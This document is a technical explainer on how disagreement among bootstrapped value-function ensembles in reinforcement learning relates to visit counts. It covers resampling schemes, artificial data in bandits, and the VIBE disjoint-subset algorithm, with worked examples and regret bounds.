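# Bootstrapped value-function ensembles as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and when their disagreement tracks visit counts

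## Value estimates, visit counts and ensembles of heads

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A bootstrapped value-function ensemble is a set of value estimators that the agent trains side by side, each on its own resampled share of the agent's experience. If the estimators agree, the agent has usually seen enough data to estimate the value well, but if they disagree, it may need more. Agents use this disagreement to decide which actions to try next or which to avoid.

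An older measure of uncertainty is a count of how often the agent has tried each action. In problems small enough to count in, theory shows that uncertainty shrinks like one over the square root of the count. The ensemble's spread agrees with this count-based measure in some settings but not in others. This matters because agents in large environments cannot count, and many rely on the spread instead.

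### States, actions and values

At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and lands in a next state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The action value, or Q-value, of an action is the expected sum of future rewards after taking that action and then following the policy:

Q(s,a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy would only have to pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for studying uncertainty about Q-values in particular.

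In a two-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, an agent starts in cell 1 and can move left or right. Moving right from cell 1 leads to cell 2, and moving right from cell 2 ends the episode with a reward of 0 or 2, with equal probability. Moving left from cell 2 leads back to cell 1, and moving left from cell 1 runs into a wall. Every move except right from cell 2 gives zero reward. The best policy is to move right twice. Under this policy, moving right has value 1 in cell 2 (the average reward) and 0.9 in cell 1. Moving left in cell 2 has value 0.81, because the agent must then move right twice to get the reward.

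The agent does not know these numbers and has to learn them. In a TD backup (TD stands for temporal difference) it moves the value of an action towards a target made of the reward plus the estimated value of the next state:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′,a′), with the maximum over the next actions a′

Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and each backup moves an estimate halfway to its target. In the first episode, the agent goes right twice and the coin gives a reward of 2. The estimate for going right in cell 1 has the target 0.9 × 0 = 0 and stays at 0, while the estimate for going right in cell 2 has the target 2 and rises to 1. In the second episode, the agent goes right twice again and the coin gives a reward of 0. The estimate for cell 1 now has the target 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and rises to 0.45, while the estimate for cell 2 falls to 0.5. The lucky reward in cell 2 has raised the estimate for cell 1,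 and its effect remains until later backups remove it.

Most interesting problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network computes the Q-values. The standard design is the deep Q-network (DQN). *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) describes the two devices that DQN relies on for stability. A replay buffer stores past transitions (s, a, r, s′), and training draws random batches from it. A target network, which is a copy of the weights updated only occasionally, supplies the next-state value in y so that the target does not shift at every step.

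The word "bootstrapping" has two meanings here. Reinforcement-learning researchers, including Sasikumar (2017) in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, say that an algorithm bootstraps when it uses a TD backup, because the backup trains one estimate towards another. In statistics, the bootstrap approximates how much an estimate would vary over fresh data. It repeatedly draws n points with replacement from a data set of n points, refits the estimator to each new set, and measures the scatter of the refitted estimates. From here on, "bootstrap" has only the statistical sense, and "TD backup" refers to the training step.

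### Two kinds of uncertainty

After 10,000 payments in cell 2, the agent's average is typically within about 0.01 of the true mean of 1, but the next payment will still be 0 or 2. The doubt about the mean was epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and that more data removes. The coin toss is aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the outcomes that no amount of data reduces. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) measures epistemic uncertainty as the variance among predictions that are all consistent with the data so far.

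An ensemble whose members each estimate a mean return can express only epistemic uncertainty. If each member instead predicts a distribution of returns, the ensemble can also express aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) measures epistemic uncertainty as the variance between members and aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of their averaged distribution.

The border between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what the learner can observe. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, point out that a quantity the model cannot identify from its inputs behaves like irreducible noise, even if a better-informed model could learn it. They trained three predictors of how a block moves when a robot pushes it, then made the floor slippery. The physical prediction error more than doubled, while the disagreement among the predictors fell by about a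 quarter. These predictors forecast the next state, not values, but value heads should have the same problem, because a change that is missing from their inputs gives no cause for their estimates to differ.

A good measure of uncertainty about Q(s,a) can be large even where the count of (s,a) is large. Suppose the agent in the corridor has moved right from cell 1 a thousand times but has nearly always turned back in cell 2. It knows exactly where moving right from cell 1 leads, but little about what that move is worth. Oren and colleagues note that a learned value can be uncertain in this way even when the agent has a perfect model of the environment.

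### The count-based bonus

The visit count n(s,a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. The idea of using it to guide exploration comes from confidence intervals. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Leslie Kaelbling's 1993 interval estimation algorithm records the number of trials and successes for each action, computes a confidence interval for each success rate, and picks the action with the highest upper bound. A poor result from one trial may be bad luck, but a middling result over a thousand trials is good evidence of the action's success rate.

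Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this idea works in problems with many states. For rewards between 0 and 1, the true mean reward lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n(s,a) )

of the observed average with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95 percent confidence the half-width is about 0.14 after 100 tries and 0.07 after 400. Four times the data halves the doubt, because the average of n independent draws has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one draw. Their simpler algorithm replaces the full interval with a single term, β/√n(s,a), where β is a constant that the user sets. This is the count-based bonus. It sits inside the equation that defines the action values, so a bonus in cell 2 also raises the value of moving there from cell 1, after discounting.

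Strehl and Littman proved that, with high probability, the resulting agent acts close to optimally on all but a limited number of steps. The guarantee helps little in a large environment. Sasikumar observes that most states there still have a count of zero when training ends, so every unvisited state gets the same bonus, however much it resembles a visited one. Cassel and Rosenberg (2026), in *Quantile of Means*, call exact counts infeasible in high-dimensional or continuous environments and note that ensembles have become the practical substitute, although the theory behind them has lagged.

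### Heads and their disagreement

A head is one of several value estimators that the agent trains together. The K heads can be separate networks or output branches on one network body, called the shared trunk. Sharing a trunk saves a great deal of computation because it learns one set of features from all the data, but Osband and colleagues acknowledge that the heads then differ less from one another. The heads start from different random weights, and each may also train on a different part of the data, assigned by stored random flags called bootstrap masks.

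Disagreement, or spread, is the standard deviation of the heads' values for the same state and action:

Q̄(s,a) = (1/K) Σₖ Qₖ(s,a)

u(s,a) = √( (1/K) Σₖ (Qₖ(s,a) − Q̄(s,a))² )

Here is how five heads might value the two actions in cell 2, if the agent has gone right many times and left only a few:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Head 5 | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
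| Left | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.41 |

Agents use these numbers in three ways. One is to pick a head at random and act as if its estimates were correct. This approximates Thompson sampling, in which an agent samples one guess from its beliefs and acts on it. Two of the five heads, 2 and 4, favour left, so the agent goes left with probability 2/5. Osband and colleagues pick a new head at the start of each episode and keep it until the end, so that the agent can pursue a distant goal without changing plans at every step.

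Another use is optimism, which adds the spread to the mean. With a weight of 1 on the spread, left scores 1.21 and right 1.07, so the agent tries left and learns more about it. Chen, Sidor and colleagues (2017), in *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles*, did this with ten heads and a weight of 0.1 on 49 Atari video games. Their agent outscored all three rivals that lacked the bonus in 30 of the games. This is decent evidence that the spread helps exploration but weak evidence that it measures visits, since a bonus can help for other reasons.

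Pessimism subtracts the spread from the value estimate. Right then scores 0.93 and left 0.39, so the agent chooses the familiar action. This suits offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot test an optimistic estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual rationale that bootstrapped Q-functions yield similar values where data are rich and diverse ones where they are scarce.

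### Three tests of whether the spread tracks visits

Researchers often compare an ensemble's spread with something other than visit counts. Diaz-Bone and colleagues measured whether it was high in states that the policy rarely reaches, and whether it correlated with the error of the value estimate. Khan and Šiljak also used error, and found a rank correlation of 0.56 one step ahead that fell to near chance over long imagined sequences. Users care about error, but it is a noisy measure of epistemic uncertainty because the value estimate for an action tried once can be right by luck. Such luck doesn't affect counts. A spread can track counts in three different senses.

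Ranking is the loosest test. A spread passes if it is largest where the count is smallest and shrinks as the count grows. That is enough for an agent that only has to pick the least familiar action. With few heads, sampling error can disturb the ranking even if the underlying spread tracks counts perfectly. If the heads' values are normally distributed, a standard deviation computed from ten of them is typically off by about 24 percent. Counts of 100 and 120 imply spreads that differ by less than 10 percent, so ten heads will often put such a pair in the wrong order.

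The rate test checks how the spread for a single state and action changes as data accumulate. It should fall like 1/√n, which is a straight line of slope −1/2 on log-log axes. If it shrinks faster, the agent stops exploring too early, and if it shrinks more slowly, the agent wastes time. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, give guarantees for a Bayesian agent under a class of priors for which epistemic uncertainty falls at exactly this rate. They also show that the rate can fail under a common prior that bases its uncertainty on the variance of the observed rewards, because that variance can be zero in a deterministic or nearly deterministic environment. Heads have the same weakness. If cell 2 always gave a reward of exactly 1, every head in a table trained to convergence on one such reward would hold the value 1, so the spread would be zero after a single visit, while the count-based bonus would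 still be at its full β.

The scale test checks whether the product u(s,a)·√n(s,a) is the same constant across states, so that a single weight can turn the spread into a count-based bonus. A spread can pass the rate test in every state and still fail the scale test, and it can then also fail to rank actions by visit count. Suppose one action has reward noise with a standard deviation of 1 and 100 tries, and another has noise of 0.2 and 25 tries. The spreads of their bootstrapped averages are about 0.1 and 0.04, so the action with four times the data looks less familiar. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related problem with an ensemble's total predictive variance, which mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty when the noise differs between states.

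A spread that grows with reward noise departs from the plain visit count, but it may be a better exploration bonus, because the average of noisier rewards is less certain after the same number of tries. Chen and colleagues cite a bandit rule, by Audibert and others, that multiplies the bonus by the observed standard deviation for this reason. Other differences in scale lack this justification. *UNIQ* (2026), a pessimistic method for offline learning, adds a normalisation step because the size of the ensemble's spread depends on the task, so a penalty weight that works for one task can be far too strong or too weak for another.

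## One action tried many times: how resampling and subset size set the spread

The link between spread and visits is easiest to study for an action with no next state. Suppose an agent has tried such an action n times, and each try gave an independent random reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The action's value is then μ, and each head estimates it by averaging rewards. Moving right from cell 2 of the corridor is one example, with μ = 1 and σ = 1.

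### Heads that each train on a random share

For every reward and every head, the agent draws a flag wₖᵢ that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. This is a Bernoulli(p) mask, and p is the subset fraction. Head k averages the rewards whose flag is 1:

Qₖ = Σᵢ wₖᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wₖᵢ

A head holds about pn rewards, so its average misses μ with a variance of about σ²/(pn). Part of that error is common to all the heads, because they share data. Any two heads have about p²n rewards in common, so the covariance of their averages is p²n·σ²/(pn)² = σ²/n. This is the error in the average of all n rewards, and comparing heads cannot reveal it. The spread captures only the remainder, σ²/(pn) − σ²/n, which gives

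u ≈ σ √( (1−p) / (pn) )

Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, prove more generally that if each data point gets an independent random weight with mean 1 and variance τ², the variance of the reweighted average is about τ²σ²/n. Dividing a Bernoulli flag by p gives it mean 1 and variance (1−p)/p. The division doesn't change the head's average because the factor cancels, so the two derivations agree.

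The number of visits enters only through 1/√n, whatever the value of p. The subset fraction changes the constant in front and has no effect on the rate. With σ = 1 and n = 100 the numbers are:

| Subset fraction p | Rewards per head | Spread between heads | Typical error of one head | Weight that turns the spread into σ/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0.100 | none |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.033 | 0.105 | 3 |
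| 0.5 | 50 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 0.173 | 0.200 | 0.58 |

At p = 0.5 the spread equals σ/√n, the standard error of the full average. Statisticians call resampling at this rate the double-or-nothing bootstrap, because they usually give each point a weight of 0 or 2. Eckles and Kaptein (2014), in *Thompson sampling with the online bootstrap*, point out that weights of 0 and 1 give the same average, since the overall scale of the weights cancels.

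At p = 1 every head computes the same average, so the spread is zero. Osband and colleagues describe this setting as an ensemble with no bootstrapping. Networks can still disagree at p = 1 because they start from different random weights, but a single stored number trained to convergence does not depend on its starting value.

A bonus weight that works at one subset fraction p needs rescaling at another. The spread is especially sensitive when p is near 1, where going from 0.9 to 0.95 cuts it from 0.033 to 0.023. Small values of p make each head less accurate. At p = 0.25, each head's error is twice that of the full average, which hurts an agent that acts on one head at a time.

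### Other ways to divide the data

The classic bootstrap draws n times with replacement from all n rewards, so it has no subset fraction. Each draw picks a given reward with probability 1/n. *Efficient Online Bootstrapping for Large Scale Learning* (2013) explains that the number of times a reward is picked is close to a Poisson variable with mean 1, even for modest n. An agent that collects rewards one at a time can therefore draw a Poisson(1) weight for each as it arrives, without knowing how many will follow. It can instead draw each weight from an exponential distribution with mean 1, in which case no weight is zero.

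Owen (2025) tabulates these schemes in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*. Their weights all have mean 1 and variance 1, apart from a 1/n correction for full-size resampling. By the τ² rule, the schemes must all give the same spread as a mask with p = 0.5.

| Scheme | Share of rewards a head uses | Spread | Chance that a head has no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli mask, p = 0.5 | 50% | σ/√n | 2⁻ⁿ |
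| Poisson(1) weights | 63% | σ/√n | e⁻ⁿ |
| Full-size resampling | 63% | σ/√n | 0 |
| Exponential(1) weights | 100% | σ/√n | 0 |
| B disjoint subsets | 1/B | σ√(B/n) | 0 once n ≥ B |

The 63 percent is 1 − 1/e, the share of distinct points in a resampled data set. A mask with p = 0.63 gives a smaller spread than the classic bootstrap, only 0.76σ/√n, because it weights its rewards equally, while resampling counts some of them two or three times. Owen measures the effect of uneven weights by an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is about n/2 for any weights with mean 1 and variance 1. A head with exponential weights therefore uses every reward but is only as precise as an average of about half of them.

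Disjoint subsets work differently. If the agent deals its rewards out to B heads in turn, no two heads share a reward, the common error disappears, and each head varies independently around μ with standard deviation σ√(B/n). Random masks with p = 1/B overlap a little and give σ√((B−1)/n). With ten heads that is 3.2σ/√n against 3.0σ/√n. Cassel and Rosenberg, who act on a quantile of the subset averages, have the same √(σ²B/n) in their error bound. (The definition of u divides by K and not K − 1, which lowers every spread here by about 5 percent when there are ten heads.)

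All of these formulas assume independent rewards. Owen and Eckles show how badly they can fail otherwise, using about 100 million Netflix film ratings. Ratings of the same film resemble one another, and the variance between films contributes to the error of the overall average with a coefficient of about 56,200. A bootstrap that reweights each rating separately gives that variance a coefficient of at most 1. Owen and Eckles instead draw one weight per film and one per rater, and weight each rating by the product of the two.

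Suppose an agent collects 100 rewards over ten episodes, and the ten rewards within each episode are identical because they share the same luck. With σ = 1, the true standard error is 1/√10, or 0.32. Drawing flags separately for each reward gives a spread of 0.1, which understates the error as much as a count of 100 visits would. Drawing one flag per head for the whole episode, as Osband and colleagues describe, brings the spread back to about 0.32. The spread then tracks the number of episodes, which in this example measures how much the agent knows better than the number of visits does.

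### Few visits and few heads

The formula for u is an approximation for large n. When n is small, a head may have no rewards, which happens with probability (1−p)ⁿ. At p = 0.5, a given head misses all of the first five rewards one time in 32, and the chance that at least one of ten heads does so is 27 percent. After ten rewards, that chance is 1 percent at p = 0.5 and 44 percent at p = 0.25. A statistician with a fixed data set can discard an empty draw and take another, as Owen suggests. In an agent, an empty head usually keeps its starting value, so the spread in the first few visits depends partly on the starting values the designer chose.

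Even if the expected spread is exactly σ/√n, the agent estimates it from only K heads, so the estimate is noisy. Owen and Eckles derive how much a variance estimated from K reweightings fluctuates. For large n its relative error is √(2/(K−1)), and the relative error of the spread is half that. This is 24 percent for ten heads, as in the ranking test, and 7 percent for a hundred. Reaching 5 percent takes about 200 heads. More visits do not reduce the relative error, because the spread and its absolute error shrink in proportion.

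The kind of weight matters slightly here. A correction term depends on the weights' kurtosis, a measure of how heavy their tails are, and double-or-nothing weights have the lowest kurtosis possible. For ten heads, ten visits and roughly normal rewards, the same formula gives an error of about 20 percent for double-or-nothing weights, 25 percent for Poisson and 32 percent for exponential.

Too few heads can also stop an agent from exploring. Eckles and Kaptein simulated ten actions, where the best gave a reward with probability 0.5 and the others with probability 0.4. The agent kept between 10 and 10,000 heads, drew one at random for each action, and took the action whose head gave the highest value. With ten heads, it sometimes settled on a worse action. If the best action doesn't have the highest value in any combination of heads, the agent stops trying it, and its estimates for that action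 can no longer improve. A version that built a new head for every decision, equivalent to having unlimited heads, performed almost exactly like Thompson sampling.

### When the spread measures noise

The σ in the formula is the standard deviation of the rewards in the agent's data. It is zero for an action that always gives a reward of 1, which is why the spread failed the rate test on deterministic rewards. The spread of the heads measures reward noise divided by √n, so without noise it contains no information about n.

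Heads that have not yet received any data from the action add some spread. If the heads start at 0 and the mask has p = 0.5, a share 2⁻ⁿ of a large ensemble is still at 0 after n visits. For an action whose reward is always 1, the spread is 0.5 after one visit, 0.17 after five and 0.03 after ten, when 1/√n is still 0.32. This novelty signal shrinks exponentially, and with ten heads it has usually disappeared by the tenth visit. If the reward is always 0, the same as the starting value, the signal never appears.

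Noisy rewards can have the same effect for a while. Cell 2 gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the first five rewards are identical one time in 16. All the heads with data then agree, possibly on a value that is wrong by 1. This false agreement can last longer when rewards are rare. An action that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.02 and otherwise 0 has a 13 percent chance of giving only zeros in its first 100 tries. Throughout those tries the heads agree perfectly on a value of 0, although the agent has good reason to keep trying the action.

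The dependence on noise that breaks the scale test can also be useful. An action with σ = 1 needs 25 times as many tries as one with σ = 0.2 to reach the same precision. At equal counts, the noisier action's spread is five times as large, and an agent choosing between the two should try that action next.

Eckles and Kaptein tested this advantage with eight actions whose noise differed. They compared a bootstrap agent with 1,000 heads against Thompson sampling with a model that assumed equal noise for every action. The bootstrap agent earned significantly more reward even when the differences in noise were fairly small, and its lead grew as they widened. Because the equal-noise assumption was false, a Bayesian model that also learned the noise levels might have closed the gap. In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) reach a compatible conclusion for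 neural networks. They find, from both theory and experiments, that bootstrapping helps when the signal-to-noise ratio varies across inputs.

So the spread's dependence on reward noise helps once the agent has enough data to estimate the noise, and when it aims to compare average rewards. It hurts early on, when a few identical rewards make the estimate look certain, and it is useless for detecting novelty where rewards are deterministic.

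### Artificial data

The harm from false certainty is clearest in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions, called arms, and there are no states. Performance is usually measured by regret, the reward an agent loses compared with always taking the best arm. A good algorithm's regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, while linear growth means that the agent keeps making the same mistake.

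*Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration* (Osband and Van Roy, 2015) includes a two-armed example. Arm 1 always gives a small reward ε. Arm 2 gives 1 with probability 2ε and otherwise 0, so its average reward is twice as high. The agent tries each arm once, then repeatedly resamples its rewards and takes the arm with the higher resampled average. The first try of arm 2 gives 0 with probability 1 − 2ε. Resampling that single reward then always gives 0, while resampling arm 1 always gives ε, so the agent takes arm 1 forever. At ε = 0.01, this happens 98 percent of the time.

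The failure does not depend on such an extreme example. Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2018), in *Garbage In, Reward Out*, prove it for any two arms that pay 0 or 1. If the better arm pays with probability μ₁ and the gap between the arms is Δ, the regret of the plain bootstrap after T rounds is at least

0.5 (1 − μ₁) Δ (T − 1)

The factor 1 − μ₁ is the chance that the better arm's first reward is 0, and the 0.5 is there because the agent breaks ties with a coin flip. For arms that pay with probability 0.6 and 0.5, the bound is about 200 lost rewards in 10,000 rounds. A common precaution is to try each arm k times before starting, which replaces 1 − μ₁ with (1 − μ₁)ᵏ. With k = 5, the bound falls to about 5 lost rewards. That may be tolerable in practice, but the bound still grows in proportion to T.

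Weights that are never zero don't help either, because a reward of 0 multiplied by any weight is still 0. Wan, Wei and colleagues (2023) show in *Multiplier Bootstrap-based Exploration* that with such weights, an agent has a probability of at least 0.5(1 − μ₁)μ₂ of trying the better arm only once, where μ₂ is the other arm's chance of giving a reward. For the same two arms, this lower bound is one run in ten.

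Osband and Van Roy fix the problem in their example by adding artificial data. Before each decision, the agent adds one artificial reward per arm, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and bootstraps the combined history. In 20 simulations of each of three bootstrap variants, agents generally failed to learn without the artificial data and explored efficiently with it. The choice of bootstrap made little difference.

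They also give an exact result for rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose each arm starts with one artificial 1 and one artificial 0, and the agent uses exponential weights. The weighted average then has exactly the beta distribution that Thompson sampling would draw from under a uniform prior, because it is a sum of exponential variables divided by a larger sum that includes them. The artificial data therefore act as the prior, and the regret guarantees for Thompson sampling carry over.

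The same two artificial rewards help less with full-size resampling than with exponential weights. *New Insights into Bootstrapping for Bandits* (Vaswani, Kveton and colleagues, 2018) studies an arm that gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, against an arm that always gives 1/4. If the risky arm has given 0 on all m pulls so far, the agent returns to it only when its bootstrapped average reaches 1/4. With exponential weights, the chance of this is (3/4)ᵐ⁺¹, or about 1 in 420 for m = 20. With resampling, the single artificial 1 must be drawn at least six times out of 22, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,900. The gap widens with m because the resampling chance falls faster than exponentially. The paper uses this to prove that regret after T rounds eventually exceeds T^(1−γ)/32 for any γ between 0 and 1, which is nearly proportional to T when γ is small.

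For γ = 1/2, however, the theorem applies only when T exceeds e^(10⁷⁰). T must be this large because, by direct calculation, the chance of recovery drops below the chance of the bad run itself only after roughly 130 zeros in a row. The theorem rules out a good guarantee for this method, but it is not evidence that an agent will fail within any realistic number of rounds.

Kveton and colleagues avoid the problem with an algorithm called Giro. For each reward observed from an arm, Giro adds *a* zeros and *a* ones to that arm's history, where *a* is a constant, so the number of artificial rewards grows with the data. With *a* = 1, the average of an arm's history tends to (μ + 1)/3. The arms keep their order, but the gaps between their averages shrink to a third of the gaps between their true means.

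This growth restores the missing dependence on visits. The table applies the bootstrap formula to an arm that always pays 0, with full-size resampling:

| Visits n | No artificial data | One 0 and one 1 in total | One 0 and one 1 per visit | 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.054 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.0098 | 0.027 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0027 | 0.01 |

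With a fixed amount of artificial data, the spread falls like 1/n, too fast to match a count-based bonus. Adding artificial data on every visit gives a spread of 0.27/√n. The constant is 0.29 for an arm whose reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the two arms have almost the same spread at the same count. The spread nearly passes the scale test, but it has lost most of its sensitivity to noise.

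For arms with rewards of 0 or 1, Giro's regret provably grows logarithmically with T when a exceeds 1/√2, or about 0.71. In simulations with ten arms and 10,000 rounds, Kveton and colleagues found that Giro beat UCB1, a standard algorithm with a count-based bonus, at every value of a they tried. Regret rose with a, and the best setting, a = 1/10, is well outside the range the proof covers. It was also the only setting that beat Thompson sampling, and only on arms with continuous rewards. This fits the formula, since more of the spread comes from the real noise when there are fewer artificial rewards.

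Wan and colleagues make the balance adjustable. They also add a 0 and a 1 for every real reward, but multiply the random weights of these artificial rewards by a constant λ. They prove near-optimal regret for any reward distribution with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. When a new reward arrives, their agent only has to draw one set of weights per head, whereas Giro resamples the whole history. In methods that explore only through added noise, the spread follows the count whatever the rewards look like, but the designer has to choose a suitable amount of noise, which made these methods less robust in Wan and colleagues' experiments.

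Every version of the repair adds information that the data do not contain. Using zeros and ones as the artificial extremes, for example, assumes that rewards are known to lie between 0 and 1. *Leveraging priors on distribution functions for multi-arm bandits* (2025) criticises bootstrap methods for depending on a suitable recipe for artificial rewards, and proposes an explicit prior over whole reward distributions instead. Deciding where to put the artificial data is also harder when there are many states. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identify the same gap in ensembles of networks and fill it by adding a fixed random function to each head.

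## Small tables of states: disjoint data subsets in place of count bonuses

In a table with many states, the value of an action depends on the values of the states it leads to, and the agent has to estimate those too. In *Quantile of Means*, Cassel and Rosenberg prove that an ensemble can explore such a table about as efficiently as an agent with a carefully built count-based bonus. Their agent, VIBE (Value Iteration with Bootstrap Ensemble), divides its data among B heads and acts on one of their most optimistic estimates, without calculating a bonus. Despite the word "Bootstrap" in its name, VIBE assigns each observation to exactly one head instead of resampling.

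The paper minimises losses instead of maximising rewards. A reward r between 0 and 1 becomes a loss of 1 − r, so an optimistic estimate is one at or below the true expected loss.

### A low quantile of subset means

For a single action with n observed losses, the estimator splits the losses into B disjoint subsets. It divides the sum of the m losses in each subset by m + 1 instead of m. It then returns the ⌈αB⌉-th smallest of the B results, where α is a small constant.

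Suppose an action costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. Twenty tries produce 11 ones, and the tries are split into five subsets of four, which contain 2, 3, 1, 2 and 3 ones. Dividing each count by 5 gives 0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. With α = 0.4, the estimator returns the second-lowest value, 0.4. The true mean is 0.5, and the ordinary average of the 20 costs is 0.55.

The proof of optimism rests on a fact about each subset. If the losses X₁, …, Xₘ are independent and nonnegative with mean μ, then

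P( (X₁ + … + Xₘ)/(m + 1) < μ ) ≥ 1/13

This follows from an inequality that Uriel Feige proved in 2004. A sum of independent nonnegative variables, each with mean at most 1, is less than its expected value plus 1 with probability at least 1/13. Dividing every loss by μ gives variables with mean 1, and their sum is below m + 1 exactly when the subset's estimate is below μ.

Without the added one, no such guarantee is possible. For example, an action might have a loss of 1 with probability 0.999 and 0 otherwise. The ordinary average of ten losses is then 1 in about 99 percent of cases, which is above the true mean of 0.999, so hardly any subset would be optimistic. With the added one, the estimate is at most 10/11, or about 0.91, so every subset is optimistic.

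Each subset is optimistic with probability at least 1/13, and the B subsets are independent because they share no data. The number of optimistic subsets therefore stochastically dominates a binomial variable with B trials and success probability 1/13, which has mean B/13. With α = 1/65, the estimate is optimistic if at least B/65 subsets are, a fifth of that mean. A standard tail bound puts the probability of falling short at no more than e^(−B/26), so setting B = 26 ln(1/δ) makes the estimate optimistic with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the scale or shape of the losses.

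An estimate of 0 would always be optimistic too, so the estimator also has to approach μ as data accumulate. As before, the means of disjoint subsets have a standard deviation of about σ√(B/n). The returned value sits a fixed number of these standard deviations below μ, so its bias shrinks at the same rate. Cassel and Rosenberg state the bound as

1.7 √(σ²B/n) + 9RB/n

where R is the largest possible loss. The constant 1.7 is too small. When the subsets are large, their means are close to normally distributed, and the lowest 1/65 of a normal distribution begins about 2.2 standard deviations below the mean. The proof drops a logarithmic factor from a tail bound, and restoring it gives a constant of about 4.7. The 1/√n rate does not change.

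### From one action to a whole table

VIBE applies the estimator to a problem with S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps each. It keeps B subsets for every combination of step, state and action. Each new transition goes to the smallest subset for its combination. This round-robin rule keeps the sizes of those B subsets within one of each other.

Before each episode, the agent plans backwards from the last step. For every state and action, head b computes

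Q_b(s,a) = Σ ( L + V(s′) ) / (m_b + 1)

where the sum runs over the m_b transitions in its subset, L is the observed loss, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. The agent takes the α-quantile of the B results for each action and picks the action with the lowest quantile. That lowest quantile becomes V(s), which all B heads then use when they estimate values one step earlier. The heads have a shared target, so the spread among them at any step reflects only the uncertainty about that step's loss and transition. Doubt about later steps arrives through V, which is already optimistic, just as a count-based bonus passes back to earlier states.

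The proof also relies on sharing V. Suppose V is optimistic at step h + 1, meaning that it is no higher than the true optimal value V\*. Replacing V by V\* can then only raise the heads' estimates, so it is enough to show that the quantile is optimistic when computed with V\*. Because V\* does not depend on the data, the terms L + V\*(s′) are independent samples and the argument for a single action applies. Repeating this from the last step back to the first shows that V is optimistic at every step.

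If each head instead used its own next-state values, this argument would have to follow a single head through several steps. The guaranteed chance that a head is optimistic at two successive steps is only 1 in 169, and it keeps falling with every further step. Taking the quantile at each step avoids this. (Shared targets can cause trouble for a pessimistic agent that learns from a fixed dataset, but VIBE is optimistic and collects new data.)

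Regret here compares the agent's total expected loss with that of the best policy. With B = 26 ln(5SAHK/δ) and α = 1/65, the paper's theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 22κ √(M·HSAK) + 1924 H³S²Aκ³

where κ = ln(20HS²AK/δ). M is the smaller of two numbers. One is H times the best policy's expected total loss. The other adds up, over the H steps, the largest variance that L + V\*(s′) has for any state and action. Correcting the constant 1.7 would raise the 22 but leave the form of the bound alone.

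The total loss in an episode is at most H, so M is at most H², and the leading term is at most proportional to √(H³SAK), apart from logarithms. No algorithm can do better than this in the worst case. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound of the same order for an algorithm with count-based bonuses. When outcomes are nearly deterministic, M is small and VIBE's leading term shrinks with it, which also matches a known lower bound. The agent gets this benefit without estimating any variance.

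### How many subsets the guarantee needs

Splitting the data into disjoint subsets requires many visits even in a small problem. With S = 10, A = 2, H = 10, K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(20,000,000) = 16.8, and 26 times that is about 438 subsets. An action needs 438 visits in the same state and at the same step of the episode before every subset holds at least one sample. The whole run contains only 10,000 transitions spread over 200 combinations of step, state and action, an average of 50 visits each.

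An empty subset has the estimate 0, the most optimistic value possible. The agent uses the seventh-lowest of the 438 estimates, which stays at 0 until at most six subsets are empty, and that takes 432 visits. For most of the run, VIBE therefore estimates a value of 0 for nearly every action and has no basis for choosing between them. The regret bound is also uninformative at this size. Regret can be at most HK = 10,000 here, and the second term of the bound alone is far larger. It drops below HK only after about three trillion episodes. The bound for the count-based algorithm in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* falls below HK once K exceeds SAH (200 here) times a constant and a logarithm.

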